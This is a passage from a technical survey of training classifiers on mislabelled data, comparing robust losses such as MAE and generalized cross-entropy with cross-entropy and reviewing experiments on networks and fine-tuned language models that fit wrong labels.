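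With K = 10 and η = 0.4, the noisy risk under MAE is 0.4 + 0.556 · R(f). Clean and noisy error rates are related in the same way, so a classifier with lower clean risk also has lower noisy risk. Under cross-entropy the order can reverse. Suppose the correct class is certain, and one model gives it a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.6, with both spreading the rest evenly over the other classes. The first has the lower clean loss, 0.01 against 0.51, but the higher noisy loss, 2.73 against 1.55, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident predictions when noise has changed the label.

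Other kinds of noise need stronger assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the noise rate varies with the input but all wrong classes remain equally likely, the clean and noisy risks still have the same minimisers when the best classifier has a clean risk of zero. If the best classifier's clean risk is ρ instead, the minimiser of the noisy risk has a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)), where η_max is the highest noise rate at any input. For ρ = 0.05, ten classes and η_max = 0.4, this bound is 0.09. For class-dependent noise, the theorem requires a clean risk of zero and that, within each true class, every wrong label is rarer than the right one. Under MAE, a clean risk of zero means a probability of 1 for the correct class at essentially every input, a condition they call restrictive.

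### One label per input

Suppose that the training set contains a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", again with ten classes and 40% noise. The noisy risk averages the loss over every label the photograph might have received, with weight 0.6 on "cat" and 0.044 on each of the other nine. Predicting "cat" with certainty then gives an average loss of 0.4, and predicting "dog" gives 0.956. The training set contains the photograph only once, with the label "dog", so there the loss is 1 for predicting "cat" and 0 for predicting "dog".

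A network that can treat each photograph separately therefore reaches zero training loss by reproducing all the labels, while a perfect classifier has a training loss of about 0.4. Liu and colleagues consider this situation in their global-minimum argument. The theorem still holds, because the interpolator's noisy risk on new examples is at least 0.4, no lower than the perfect classifier's.

A small model cannot treat photographs separately. The parameters that decide about one cat also decide about thousands of others, most of them correctly labelled, so the average over the sample behaves much like the expectation. Ghosh and colleagues make this precise for families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Training on noisy labels then gives a clean error that exceeds the best in the family by at most

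ε/(1 − ηK/(K − 1)),

where ε goes to zero as the number of examples n grows relative to the VC dimension. With ten classes, the noise multiplies ε by 1.8 at a rate of 40% and by 9 at a rate of 80%. An overparametrized model can fit any labels on its n training examples, so its VC dimension is at least n, and the bound gives no guarantee.

This gap remains even when the flip probabilities are known exactly. One method multiplies the network's class probabilities by the known flip probabilities and compares the result with the noisy labels. In the ten-class example, the corrected probability of the written label is 0.044 + 0.556 · p_y, which is largest at p_y = 1. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* that a network with enough capacity minimises the corrected loss by fitting the written labels, as it does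 with ordinary cross-entropy.

### The ideal solutions of cross-entropy and MAE

The theorem does not show that training with MAE gives better decisions than training with cross-entropy, even with unlimited data. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, compare the minimisers of the two risks under label noise that makes all wrong classes equally likely, with a rate ω that may depend on the input but stays below (K − 1)/K.

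Cross-entropy is strictly proper, which means that the true label probabilities are the unique minimiser of its expected value. On noisy data, it therefore leads to the probabilities of the noisy labels. If g_k is the true probability of class k at some input, the probability of the noisy label k is

(1 − ωK/(K − 1)) · g_k + ω/(K − 1).

This function of g_k is increasing and the same for every class, so the most probable class stays the most probable. The minimiser of cross-entropy on noisy data therefore has the same decision boundaries as the minimiser on clean data.

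MAE leads to a different solution. Its expected value at an input is 1 minus the sum of g_k · p_k over all classes. This is linear in the predicted probabilities, so it is minimized by assigning probability 1 to the most probable class. The table shows both solutions for a photograph that is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, with ten classes and 40% noise.

| | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight classes |
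|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Ideal solution of cross-entropy on noisy labels | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Ideal solution of MAE on clean or noisy labels | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both solutions choose "cat", but neither is calibrated. When a calibrated model gives classes a probability of 0.7, for example, those classes are correct 70% of the time. On photographs like this one, "cat" is right 70% of the time, but cross-entropy gives it a probability of 43% and MAE gives it 100%. Olmin and Lindsten prove that the noisy probabilities have a higher average entropy than the true ones and are never calibrated with respect to the clean labels.

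They also prove that a loss cannot be strictly proper if this noise leaves its minimisers unchanged, because a strictly proper loss would have different minimisers on clean and noisy data. For every symmetric loss, there is some distribution on which at least one minimiser is not calibrated. With two classes, for example, the minimiser of a symmetric loss takes only two values, one on each side of the decision boundary, and these match the true frequencies only by coincidence. The fully confident predictions that minimise MAE are justified if every input has one definite class. Ghosh and colleagues write that the true probabilities minimise MAE, but their formula measures the distance to the vector of true probabilities instead of averaging the loss over labels.

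If the noise favours particular classes, MAE has no advantage either. In the earlier example, where noise turned 40% of the labels of class 0 into class 1, the best classifier for the noisy labels moved its threshold from 1/2 to 1/6. MAE is minimized by predicting the most frequent noisy label, so its threshold also moves to 1/6. The assumption of zero clean risk excludes this case, because inputs between the two thresholds can belong to either class.

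Olmin and Lindsten describe two phases of training. The model first approaches the minimiser of the risk, then moves away from it as it overfits. Since the minimisers of both losses give good accuracy, any practical advantage of MAE has to come from how the model trains.

### The weight of each example

Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, separate the effect of an example on training into a direction, which is the same for most of these losses, and a weight, which is not. A network first computes a score s_k for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)). Define the margin of an example with training label y as

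Δ = s_y − log(sum of exp(s_k) over all k ≠ y).

Then p_y = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), so p_y depends only on the margin, and its derivative with respect to Δ is p_y(1 − p_y). For a loss ℓ(p_y), the chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = ℓ′(p_y) · p_y(1 − p_y) · (gradient of Δ).

The gradient of Δ with respect to the scores is 1 for the labelled class and −p_k/(1 − p_y) for each other class k. Its absolute entries add up to 2, whatever the prediction, so the loss affects only the factor in front. Without its minus sign, this factor is the sample weight

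w = −ℓ′(p_y) · p_y(1 − p_y).

For cross-entropy, ℓ′ is −1/p_y, which gives w = 1 − p_y. For MAE, ℓ′ is −1, which gives w = p_y(1 − p_y).

| p_y | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| MAE | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

Multiplying all example weights by a constant only changes the effective step size, so the ratios between weights matter more than their absolute values. An example with p_y = 0.01 has about twice the weight of one with p_y = 0.5 under cross-entropy, but only about one twenty-fifth of its weight under MAE. Suppose a cat image is mislabeled "dog", and the network has learned what cats look like and gives "dog" a probability of 0.01. The wrong label then has almost no effect on the next step under MAE, but close to the maximum effect under cross-entropy.

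MAE in classification thus behaves more like Tukey's biweight, whose influence falls again for large residuals, than like absolute error in regression, whose influence is the same for every residual. Unlike the biweight, MAE never gives an example zero weight, so no example drops out of training entirely.

Zhang and Sabuncu concluded that MAE "treats every sample equally" because its gradient lacks the factor 1/p_y found in that of cross-entropy. This comparison omits the factor p_y(1 − p_y) in the gradient of p_y with respect to the scores. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, included it by taking the gradients of both losses with respect to the scores. The resulting weights, 2(1 − p_y) for cross-entropy and 4p_y(1 − p_y) for MAE, match those of Ou and Zhang up to constants.

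### Slow starts with many classes

The weight MAE gives an example depends only on p_y, the probability the network assigns to its label. Early in training, this probability is low for every example, so correctly labeled examples get little weight too. With 100 classes, an untrained network assigns each label a probability of about 0.01, so each example's weight is also about 0.01.

Ou and Zhang calculate the starting margin more exactly. If the initial scores are independent standard normal numbers, its mean is approximately

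−log(K − 1) − 1/2 + (e − 1)/(2(K − 1)),

which is about −2.6 for ten classes and −5.1 for 100. At a margin of −5.1, MAE's weight is about 2% of its maximum, while that of cross-entropy is 99% of its maximum.

A simplified model shows how much this slows training. In the model, each example's margin grows at a rate equal to its weight, and both losses are scaled to a maximum weight of 1. With ten classes, p_y reaches one half after 3.5 units of time under cross-entropy and 4.7 under MAE. With 100 classes, the times are 6.1 and 43. Training schedules usually reduce the step size towards zero, and Ou and Zhang argue that under MAE this happens before the margins have improved much.

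Wang and colleagues instead argue that MAE fits poorly because its weights vary too little between examples. If p_y is uniformly distributed, their variance is 0.09, against 0.33 for cross-entropy. Ou and Zhang object that MAE also underfits correctly labelled data. The remedy Wang and colleagues propose, a loss called IMAE with weight exp(T · p_y(1 − p_y)), fits Ou and Zhang's explanation at least as well. With T = 8, the weight at p_y = 0.5 is only about seven times that at p_y = 0.01, compared with 25 times under MAE, so examples with low probabilities no longer get so little relative weight at the start of training.

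Ou and Zhang's remedy keeps MAE's weight function but evaluates it at a shifted or rescaled margin, so that the starting weight no longer depends on the number of classes. They could not determine whether the resulting losses remain symmetric, and therefore whether the noise-tolerance theorem still applies.

### Late training

Correctly labelled examples of a class resemble one another, so their gradients largely agree and their margins rise together. As the network learns the class, it gives less probability to wrong labels. MAE amplifies this difference between correctly and wrongly labelled examples because, early in training, it gives more weight to examples with higher p_y. Cross-entropy counteracts it by giving the most weight to examples with the lowest p_y.

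The advantage of MAE shrinks once the network has fitted the correct labels, because the weights on those labels then approach zero as well. The table gives the share of the total weight that falls on the wrong labels at three illustrative stages, assuming ten classes and 40% wrong labels.

| Stage | p_y, correct labels | p_y, wrong labels | Wrong labels' share, cross-entropy | Wrong labels' share, MAE |
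|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40% | 40% |
| General pattern learned | 0.9 | 0.01 | 87% | 7% |
| Correct labels almost perfectly fitted | 0.999 | 0.01 | 99.8% | 87% |

These shares measure the size of the gradients, not their direction. Gradients from wrong labels partly cancel, so a network can learn the general pattern even under cross-entropy. Late in training, however, the correct labels produce almost no gradient, and a network with enough capacity can then fit the wrong labels one by one.

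MAE mainly delays the fitting of wrong labels. In the simplified model, the time for a wrong label to reach p_y = 1/2 grows like 1/p_y under MAE and like log(1/p_y) under cross-entropy. Starting from p_y = 0.01, it takes 27 units of time under MAE and 5.6 under cross-entropy. Starting from p_y = 0.0001, it takes about 2,500 under MAE and about 10 under cross-entropy. A network trained with MAE for long enough at a constant step size does fit the wrong labels, as experiments by Ou and Zhang confirm. MAE also slows the learning of rare or difficult examples with correct labels, because p_y is low for them too.

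### Compromises between cross-entropy and MAE

Most later robust losses change the weight function to speed up the start of training while giving wrong labels less weight than cross-entropy does. For 100 classes, the last column gives the weight at the starting margin as a percentage of the loss's maximum weight.

| Loss | Formula | Sample weight | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 1 − p_y | 99% |
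| MAE | 1 − p_y | p_y(1 − p_y) | 2% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | (1 − p_y^q)/q | p_y^q · (1 − p_y) | 9% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | −(1 − q) log p_y + q(1 − p_y) | (1 − q + q·p_y)(1 − p_y) | 85% |
| Asymmetric unhinged loss, a = 1.1, q = 5 | (a − p_y)^q / q, minus a constant | (a − p_y)^(q − 1) times MAE's weight | 8% |

Zhang and Sabuncu introduced generalized cross-entropy, which approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals MAE at q = 1. Between these values the loss is not symmetric, but with ten classes and q = 0.7 its sum over all labels stays between 11.4 and 12.9. This bounded sum gives a weaker version of the theorem. At a noise rate of 40%, the classifier that minimises the noisy risk has a clean risk within 0.114 of the lowest possible. For comparison, the loss on one example is at most 1.43.

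Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version that is constant when p_y is at most some threshold, so those examples have no weight. They set the threshold to 0.5. With ten classes, nearly every example starts below that, so training alternates between updating the network and deciding which examples to leave out.

*Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) adds to cross-entropy a reverse term that swaps the prediction and the label. The "symmetric" in its name is unrelated to the theorem. The reverse term contains the logarithm of zero, which the method replaces with a negative constant A. This gives −A(1 − p_y), which equals the full form of MAE, 2(1 − p_y), when A = −2. The combined loss has a high starting weight, but for the same reason it still gives wrong labels a weight of at least 1 − q when p_y is close to zero.

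### Normalized and asymmetric losses

*Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) also makes a loss symmetric by dividing it by the sum of its values over all labels, so that the normalized values always add up to 1. The theorem then applies even to normalized cross-entropy, which is log p_y divided by the sum of log p_k over all labels k.

The gradient of normalized cross-entropy is that of cross-entropy multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the predictions become more certain, plus a term that makes them more certain. According to Ou and Zhang, this factor is therefore largest at the start of training and then declines too quickly for the network to fit difficult data. MAE has the opposite problem, because it gives examples too little weight early in training, so adding the two losses lets each compensate for the other.

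The 2020 paper justifies such combinations differently, as pairing an "active" loss, which depends only on the labelled class, with a "passive" one, which also explicitly lowers the probabilities of the other classes. Ou and Zhang reply that whether a loss is active or passive depends on how one writes it. *Active Negative Loss* (2024), which builds on the distinction, writes MAE as a sum over all classes and differentiates it with respect to the class probabilities, obtaining −1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other. Wang and colleagues differentiate the equivalent form 2(1 − p_y) and obtain −2 and 0. Since the probabilities add up to 1, both versions give the same gradient with respect to the scores and train the network identically.

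*Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) extends the guarantee beyond symmetric noise. Suppose that each label k occurs at an input with frequency w_k and that label t is the most frequent. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* defines a loss as asymmetric if the prediction that minimises w₁L(f(x), 1) + … + w_K L(f(x), K) is the one that minimises L(f(x), t) alone, which gives label t a probability of 1. MAE meets this definition. With such a loss, the minimiser of the noisy risk is correct everywhere if the true label is the most frequent one at every input, however the other labels are distributed.

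The guarantee conflicts with fast training, though. The asymmetric unhinged loss meets the definition for all such frequencies if q is at most 1, but its weight at the start of training, relative to its maximum, is then no higher than MAE's. Ou and Zhang tuned the loss for 100 classes and chose a = 1.1 and q = 5. For q above 1, the condition requires every wrong label's frequency to be at most ((a − 1)/a)^(q − 1) times the true label's. With the tuned values, this factor is about 0.00007, so the guarantee does not cover any realistic amount of noise.

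### A loss with constant weight

There is a loss that does treat every example equally. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show that every loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label, and that the split is unique up to constants. To obtain the symmetric part, they subtract from the loss its average over all K labels. For squared error this gives MAE, up to constants. For cross-entropy it gives the multi-class unhinged loss,

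−s_y + (s_1 + … + s_K)/K.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is 1/K − 1 for the labelled class and 1/K for every other class, whatever the network predicts. Correctly labelled examples therefore keep their full weight after the network has fitted them, and in the example with 40% noise, the wrong labels' share of the total weight stays at 40% throughout training. MAE, by contrast, reduces the weight of wrong labels. Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose two losses that move gradually between these strategies.

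They also prove that, up to constants and apart from trivial cases, the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never increases when the labelled class's score increases. The main step is that if K convex functions add up to a constant, each equals that constant minus the sum of the others, which is convex. Each function is therefore concave as well as convex, so it must be linear.

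Because the unhinged loss is linear, a network that can raise the score of every training label can reduce the loss without limit. There is then no global minimum, so the argument of Liu and colleagues does not apply. The outcome depends on when training stops and on what limits the size of the scores. Dividing the score vector by its length bounds the loss and gives the symmetric part of another common loss, one minus the cosine of the angle between the scores and the one-hot label.

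## Experiments: neural networks trained to fit wrong labels

In theory, a network that fits wrong labels could predict almost perfectly or no better than chance, depending on the model and the data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that standard networks reach zero training error even when every label in an image dataset is replaced with a random one. These networks can only guess on new images, because the random labels have no relation to the images, yet the same architectures predicted well when trained on correct labels. Most later experiments corrupt only some of the labels.

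The stated noise rate in these experiments can be higher than the share of wrong labels. Mallinar and colleagues drew each wrong label from the other classes, so 20% noise means 20% wrong labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) redrew each label with probability p from all K classes. The draw sometimes returns the true label, so the expected share of wrong labels is p − p/K. At a stated rate of 20%, that is 18% with ten classes and 10% with two.

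### Error that follows the noise rate

Mallinar and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class problem, with birds, cats, deer and dogs in one class and aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks in the other. This leaves at most 40,000 training images. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels and trained a Wide ResNet 28×10 on training sets of several sizes. This image network has 28 layers and about 36 million parameters, or roughly 900 per image in the full training set. They used neither weight decay, which penalises large weights, nor dropout, which switches off random units during training, so that the network would fit every label. They trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training set) and averaged three runs.

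The clean test error rose with the share of flipped labels. As the training set grew, the error at each noise rate settled at a value above zero, so Mallinar and colleagues call the overfitting tempered. For large training sets, the error plotted against the flip rate approached a straight line with a slope of one. With 20% of the labels flipped, a fully trained network therefore errs on about 20% of clean test images, as the one-nearest-neighbour rule does.

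The same pattern appeared with all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and up to 90% wrong labels, with photographs of house numbers, and with an older type of image network. It appeared even when the correct label was the same for every input. In that experiment, the inputs lay on a sphere in ten dimensions, and a three-layer network was trained on up to 360,000 examples. Flipping a small share of the labels was enough to cause errors on clean data. Ten dimensions is far fewer than Kornowski and colleagues needed to prove benign overfitting for this kind of target.

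There is no theoretical explanation for the slope of one. In kernel regression the excess error is also proportional to the noise, but the factor is usually smaller than one. Mallinar and colleagues suggest that classification may be more sensitive to noise than regression.

The harm comes from fitting the wrong labels late in training, not just from their presence in the data. In a regression experiment, the correct response was always 1, and every training response had Gaussian noise of variance 1 added. Early in training, the training and test errors fell together, and the test error came close to the lowest possible value. Once the training error dropped below the noise variance, which is possible only by fitting noise, the test error began to rise, and it eventually levelled off. The networks trained on house numbers also came close to benign behaviour if training stopped at the best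 moment.

All these curves estimate a limit from finite samples, and the image datasets are moderately sized. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks overfit benignly on some other realistic task.

### Less harm in wider networks

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, asked whether wrong labels harm a larger network less. They use "benign" in a looser sense, to mean that validation accuracy does not fall as the network fits more of its training examples. By this standard, a ResNet18 overfits benignly on the original CIFAR-10 labels. When they flipped 10 to 60% of the labels, its validation accuracy rose and then fell during 200 epochs of training, and it fell more steeply at higher noise rates.

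To test the effect of width, they fixed the noise at 20% and trained a 16-layer Wide ResNet on all 50,000 images. They set the width factor, which multiplies the number of channels in each layer, to seven values between 1 and 4. Training used cross-entropy and a weight decay of 0.0005, with four runs per setting. The accuracy at the end of training rose with width, most steeply among the narrow networks. The best accuracy reached at any point during training hardly depended on width, so wider networks lost less accuracy between their best point and the end of training.

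Part of the steep gain among narrow networks may come from double descent, in which test error peaks when a network has barely enough parameters to fit the training labels and then falls as the network grows. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting arbitrary labels for 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 0.5 million parameters. The narrowest network in the sweep has about 0.2 million and the widest about 2.7 million, so the sweep starts below this estimated peak and ends well above it.

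Wen and colleagues prove a supporting theorem about linear classifiers. Inputs in two classes scatter around the centres μ and −μ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of p directions, and each of the n training labels flips with probability ρ. Training with the logistic loss leads to the classifier that separates the noisy training labels with the widest margin. If p/n stays at a fixed ratio r > 1 and the centres are far enough apart, the classifier's error goes to zero without label noise, but label noise keeps it above a constant that depends on r and ρ.

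The proof uses the roughly ρn/2 training examples from one class that carry the wrong label. Their average lies at a distance of about σ√(2r/ρ) from the centre of their true class. Because the classifier fits all of these wrong labels, this average is on the wrong side of its boundary. The class centre is therefore at most that distance from the boundary, and a new example from the class lands on the wrong side with probability at least Φ(−√(2r/ρ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

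This bound falls as r grows, which agrees with the experiment on width. For ρ = 0.4 and twice as many parameters as examples, however, it guarantees an error of only at least about 0.08%. Because it is a lower bound, it also doesn't prove that the error falls with more parameters. The theorem rules out perfectly benign overfitting at a fixed ratio, but it does not explain the size of the drop in the ResNets.

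Widening a network evidently does not make overfitting benign in every training regime. The Wide ResNet trained by Mallinar and colleagues had 900 parameters per image, far more than any network in Wen and colleagues' sweep, but its clean error was still about as high as the noise rate. The two set-ups differ in weight decay, among other things, so their results don't form a single curve of error against size.

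### Error that rises again at large width

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that in some cases, as a network gets wider, its test loss falls, sometimes with the usual peak on the way, and then rises again. They call this later rise the "final ascent". They observed it in two-layer networks on handwritten digits, and in ResNet34 and vision transformers on CIFAR images.

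Whether it occurs depends on the noise, the sample size and the weight penalty together. The table lists their results for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Loss | Label noise | Weight penalty | Test loss rises again at large width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Cross-entropy | 40% symmetric | 0.0005 | No |
| 50,000 | Cross-entropy | 30% asymmetric | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 10,000 | Squared error | 20% symmetric | 0.0005 | No |
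| 10,000 | Squared error | 20% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
| 10,000 | Cross-entropy | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | No |
| 2,500 | Cross-entropy | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |

The two studies are consistent where they overlap. Wen and colleagues found no final ascent with 50,000 images, cross-entropy, 20% symmetric noise and a penalty of 0.0005. Xue and colleagues also found none under the same conditions with 40% noise. They saw the ascent when they made the task harder, by using fewer images or concentrating the noise on particular classes, or when they doubled the penalty.

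Xue and colleagues attribute the ascent to a high ratio of noise to sample size, and the last two rows of the table support this. But the ratio cannot be the only cause. With 10,000 images and a penalty of 0.001, the loss rose again at 20% noise in networks trained on squared error, but not at 60% noise in networks trained on cross-entropy. Those runs differed in both loss function and length, so the table does not show which matters.

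Their explanation comes from a linear model. A random matrix turns d Gaussian input variables into p features, and ridge regression fits n noisy responses with these features. The number of examples grows much faster than d and p, while κ = σ²d/n, the noise variance divided by the number of examples per input variable, stays fixed. In this limit, the test error has an exact formula, in which the contribution from noise grows with the width p and levels off at κ.

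Suppose that the signal has variance 1, κ is 0.5 and the penalty, divided by the number of examples per input, is 1. The formula then gives these errors on clean test data:

| Width p | d | 2d | 4d | 10d | 100d | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Without a penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty causes the ascent in this example. A wider network has more features, so it can produce the same prediction with smaller weights, and a fixed penalty has less effect on it. As the width grows, the error therefore approaches that of an unpenalised network. If the penalty grew in proportion to the width, the benefit would remain, and with the best such penalty the error would fall to 0.33. This also explains why Xue and colleagues see a more pronounced ascent with a stronger penalty, because it lowers the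 error at intermediate widths but helps the widest networks little.

The model never fits its training data exactly, because examples vastly outnumber features, and this seriously limits it as an account of interpolation. It is also linear in the d inputs, so widening it beyond d adds no new functions and no weak directions that could absorb noise. In simulations with 100 inputs and 50 to 400 examples, Xue and colleagues still found an ascent, and with only 20 examples the noise contribution rose and then fell. In neural networks, extra width adds new functions, so the linear model may explain the role of the penalty but not the whole effect.

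Results with asymmetric noise are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, this noise relabels trucks as cars, birds as aeroplanes and deer as horses, and swaps the labels of cats and dogs, while the other five classes keep their labels. Xue and colleagues define the noise level as the share of wrong labels in the whole training set. Taken literally, a level of 30% means that 60% of the labels in the five affected classes are wrong, so most cats are labelled "dog". Many studies instead count the share within the affected classes, in which case most labels in those classes are still correct at 30%. On CIFAR-100, where the errors stay within groups of five similar classes, asymmetric noise did not clearly strengthen the ascent.

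The studies also use different measures of error. Wen and colleagues report accuracy in the width experiment, whereas the final ascent is a rise in test loss. If a network becomes more confident in its mistakes without making more of them, cross-entropy rises while accuracy stays the same, so the two measures need not be best at the same width.

### Random exceptions to an exact rule

Networks trained on arithmetic can tolerate many wrong labels. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters on part of the table of an operation, such as division modulo 97, and tested it on the rest. In one run, the network fitted nearly all its training equations within 1,000 steps but took almost a million steps to become accurate on new ones. This delayed learning is called "grokking".

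In a further experiment, they gave between 0 and 3,000 randomly chosen training equations the answers of other equations and left the test equations correct. Every run reached 100% training accuracy at some point, and the number of these outliers had little effect on when this happened. Up to 1,000 outliers also had little effect on test accuracy. With more, the network needed a larger share of the table to learn the operation.

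The tables in the study have about 9,300 to 14,400 entries. If the training set holds half of a table, 1,000 outliers are about 14 to 21% of it, and 3,000 are about 42 to 64%. A network that behaved like those of Mallinar and colleagues would get new equations wrong about as often as its training answers were wrong. But the network in this study could learn the exact rule and memorize up to 1,000 outliers with little loss of accuracy on other equations, which is close to benign overfitting.

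It probably helps that the correct answer always follows from the equation and that one compact rule covers the whole table, whereas no such rule separates cats from dogs. Power and colleagues also used strong weight decay in most of their runs and found it the most effective of the techniques they tried for learning from less data.

Similar results exist for language models trained on tasks with an exact answer. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on data that included sums with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct answer is 5485). By the end, all models reproduced the wrong training answers almost perfectly and were also almost perfect on new, correct problems. Earlier, by step 4,000, they gave the correct answer to nearly every mislabelled sum, although they had never seen those answers in training. They learned the wrong answers only after that.

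Networks can also fit wrong labels before they learn the underlying rule. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic with wrong labels quickly reached 100% training accuracy but became accurate on new problems only much later. They fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones, and the gap was larger at low noise rates. Larger models fitted the training data faster under three optimisers. The amount of data may explain the difference between the two studies. Power and colleagues saw a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising mainly when the training set was barely large enough to learn the operation. With more data, accuracy on training and new equations rose together.

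### Pretrained language models

Models that have already learned from other data could use that knowledge to resist wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) continued the training of three language models on new tasks (fine-tuning). One task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, with 20, 30 or 40% of the training labels flipped. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

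| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

If clean error matched the noise rate, accuracy would be at most about 80, 70 and 60% in the three noisy columns. Only Qwen2's accuracy at 40% noise is close to that level. At 20% noise, all three models lost less than 4 points. Size alone does not explain the differences, because the smallest model lost less accuracy than the middle one at every noise rate.

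Individual scores in these results may be off by more than a few points. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% wrong labels than with none. When it was trained to answer questions from a passage, with random wrong answers in the training set, its score fell from 85.7 to 79.0 at 20% noise and 52.2 at 30%, then rose to 73.9 at 40%. In English-to-French translation, replacing 40% of the reference translations with unrelated sentences lowered its score only from 52.0 to 50.4.

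Test accuracy also doesn't show whether the models fitted the wrong labels. The researchers trained all the parameters of GPT-2, but for Qwen2 and Llama-2 they used low-rank adapters, which leave the original parameters fixed and train a much smaller set of added ones. According to the paper, Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that such methods are less affected by label noise than full fine-tuning, and attributed this to a limited capacity to memorise. An adapted model with billions of parameters may therefore not be overparametrized in the relevant sense, because too few of them can change.

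Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained all 395 million parameters of a model that reads a message, such as a customer's support request, and chooses among named options. They used the model's own calibration-aware loss and only 2,818 training examples, which a larger language model had written and labelled. They replaced some of these labels with other options and tested the model on 1,065 new examples whose labels they left unchanged.

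Accuracy was 86.9% without added noise. It fell by 0.2 points with 10% symmetric noise, 3.4 points with 20% and 8.7 points with 40%. The interval for the change at 10% noise runs from a 1.7-point drop to a 1.4-point gain, so a single run could not detect an effect. The model has about 140,000 parameters per training example, but training lasted only four epochs, or 160 updates. The model may not have fitted the wrong labels in so short a run, so the small drops in accuracy are weak evidence that a large pretrained model can fit them harmlessly.

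### Injected noise and real mistakes

An experimenter who injects noise knows which labels are wrong and what they should have been, and so can vary only the noise rate and track the wrongly labelled examples separately during training. *Reason to Rote* needed the correct answers to show that models at first answer mislabelled sums correctly. But comparing results with the baseline without added noise measures only the effect of the added errors, because mistakes already in the dataset affect the baseline too.

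Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 500 epochs, more than five times the usual length, and its test loss rose as it fitted more of the training set. They conjecture that wrong labels in ImageNet are responsible, since randomly flipping labels in CIFAR-10 has a similar effect. But this similarity doesn't prove that the cause is the same. ImageNet also has far more classes, and the network has roughly 10⁷ parameters, about a hundredth of the number Belkin and colleagues estimate it would need to be overparametrized on ImageNet.

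Real mistakes are also less random than symmetric noise. Khan and Misri tested the effect of less random errors by replacing 20% of the labels with the wrong option that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from symmetric noise at the same rate. They identified the confusable options from the test examples, which may exaggerate the difference. Each figure comes from one run.

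They then had a language model from another family label the test examples, and it disagreed with the existing labels on 3.5% of them. Of 33 disagreements about named options, 16 involved the same confusable option as in the noise experiment. Interpolating between the runs, they estimate that a 3.5% error rate would reduce performance by about 0.1 points if the errors were symmetric and 1.3 points if they were confusable. Most experiments inject noise at 20% or more, where the effects are easier to measure but may not resemble those at such low rates.

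Systematic label errors can harm a model even if it doesn't interpolate the training data. If many cats are labelled "dog", even a model too small to memorise single images can learn the mistake as a rule. A higher clean error after training on such data can therefore come from both learning a wrong pattern and fitting individual wrong labels. Networks usually fit random exceptions late in training, so comparing the final clean error with the lowest one reached during training, as in the experiments of Mallinar and of Wen, helps to separate the two effects.

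Experiments with naturally occurring errors are rarer. Xue and colleagues used a dataset of car photographs with wrong labels from web searches, at rates of about 30% and 70%. They varied the number of trainable weights by fixing a random share of the weights at zero. At both rates, the test loss was lowest at an intermediate share of trainable weights, so the disadvantage of the largest models also occurs with natural label errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues in which the language model BERT was robust to synthetic label noise but lost much more accuracy when the errors depended on the input, as human labellers' errors do.

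## Experiments: robust losses against cross-entropy on mislabelled images

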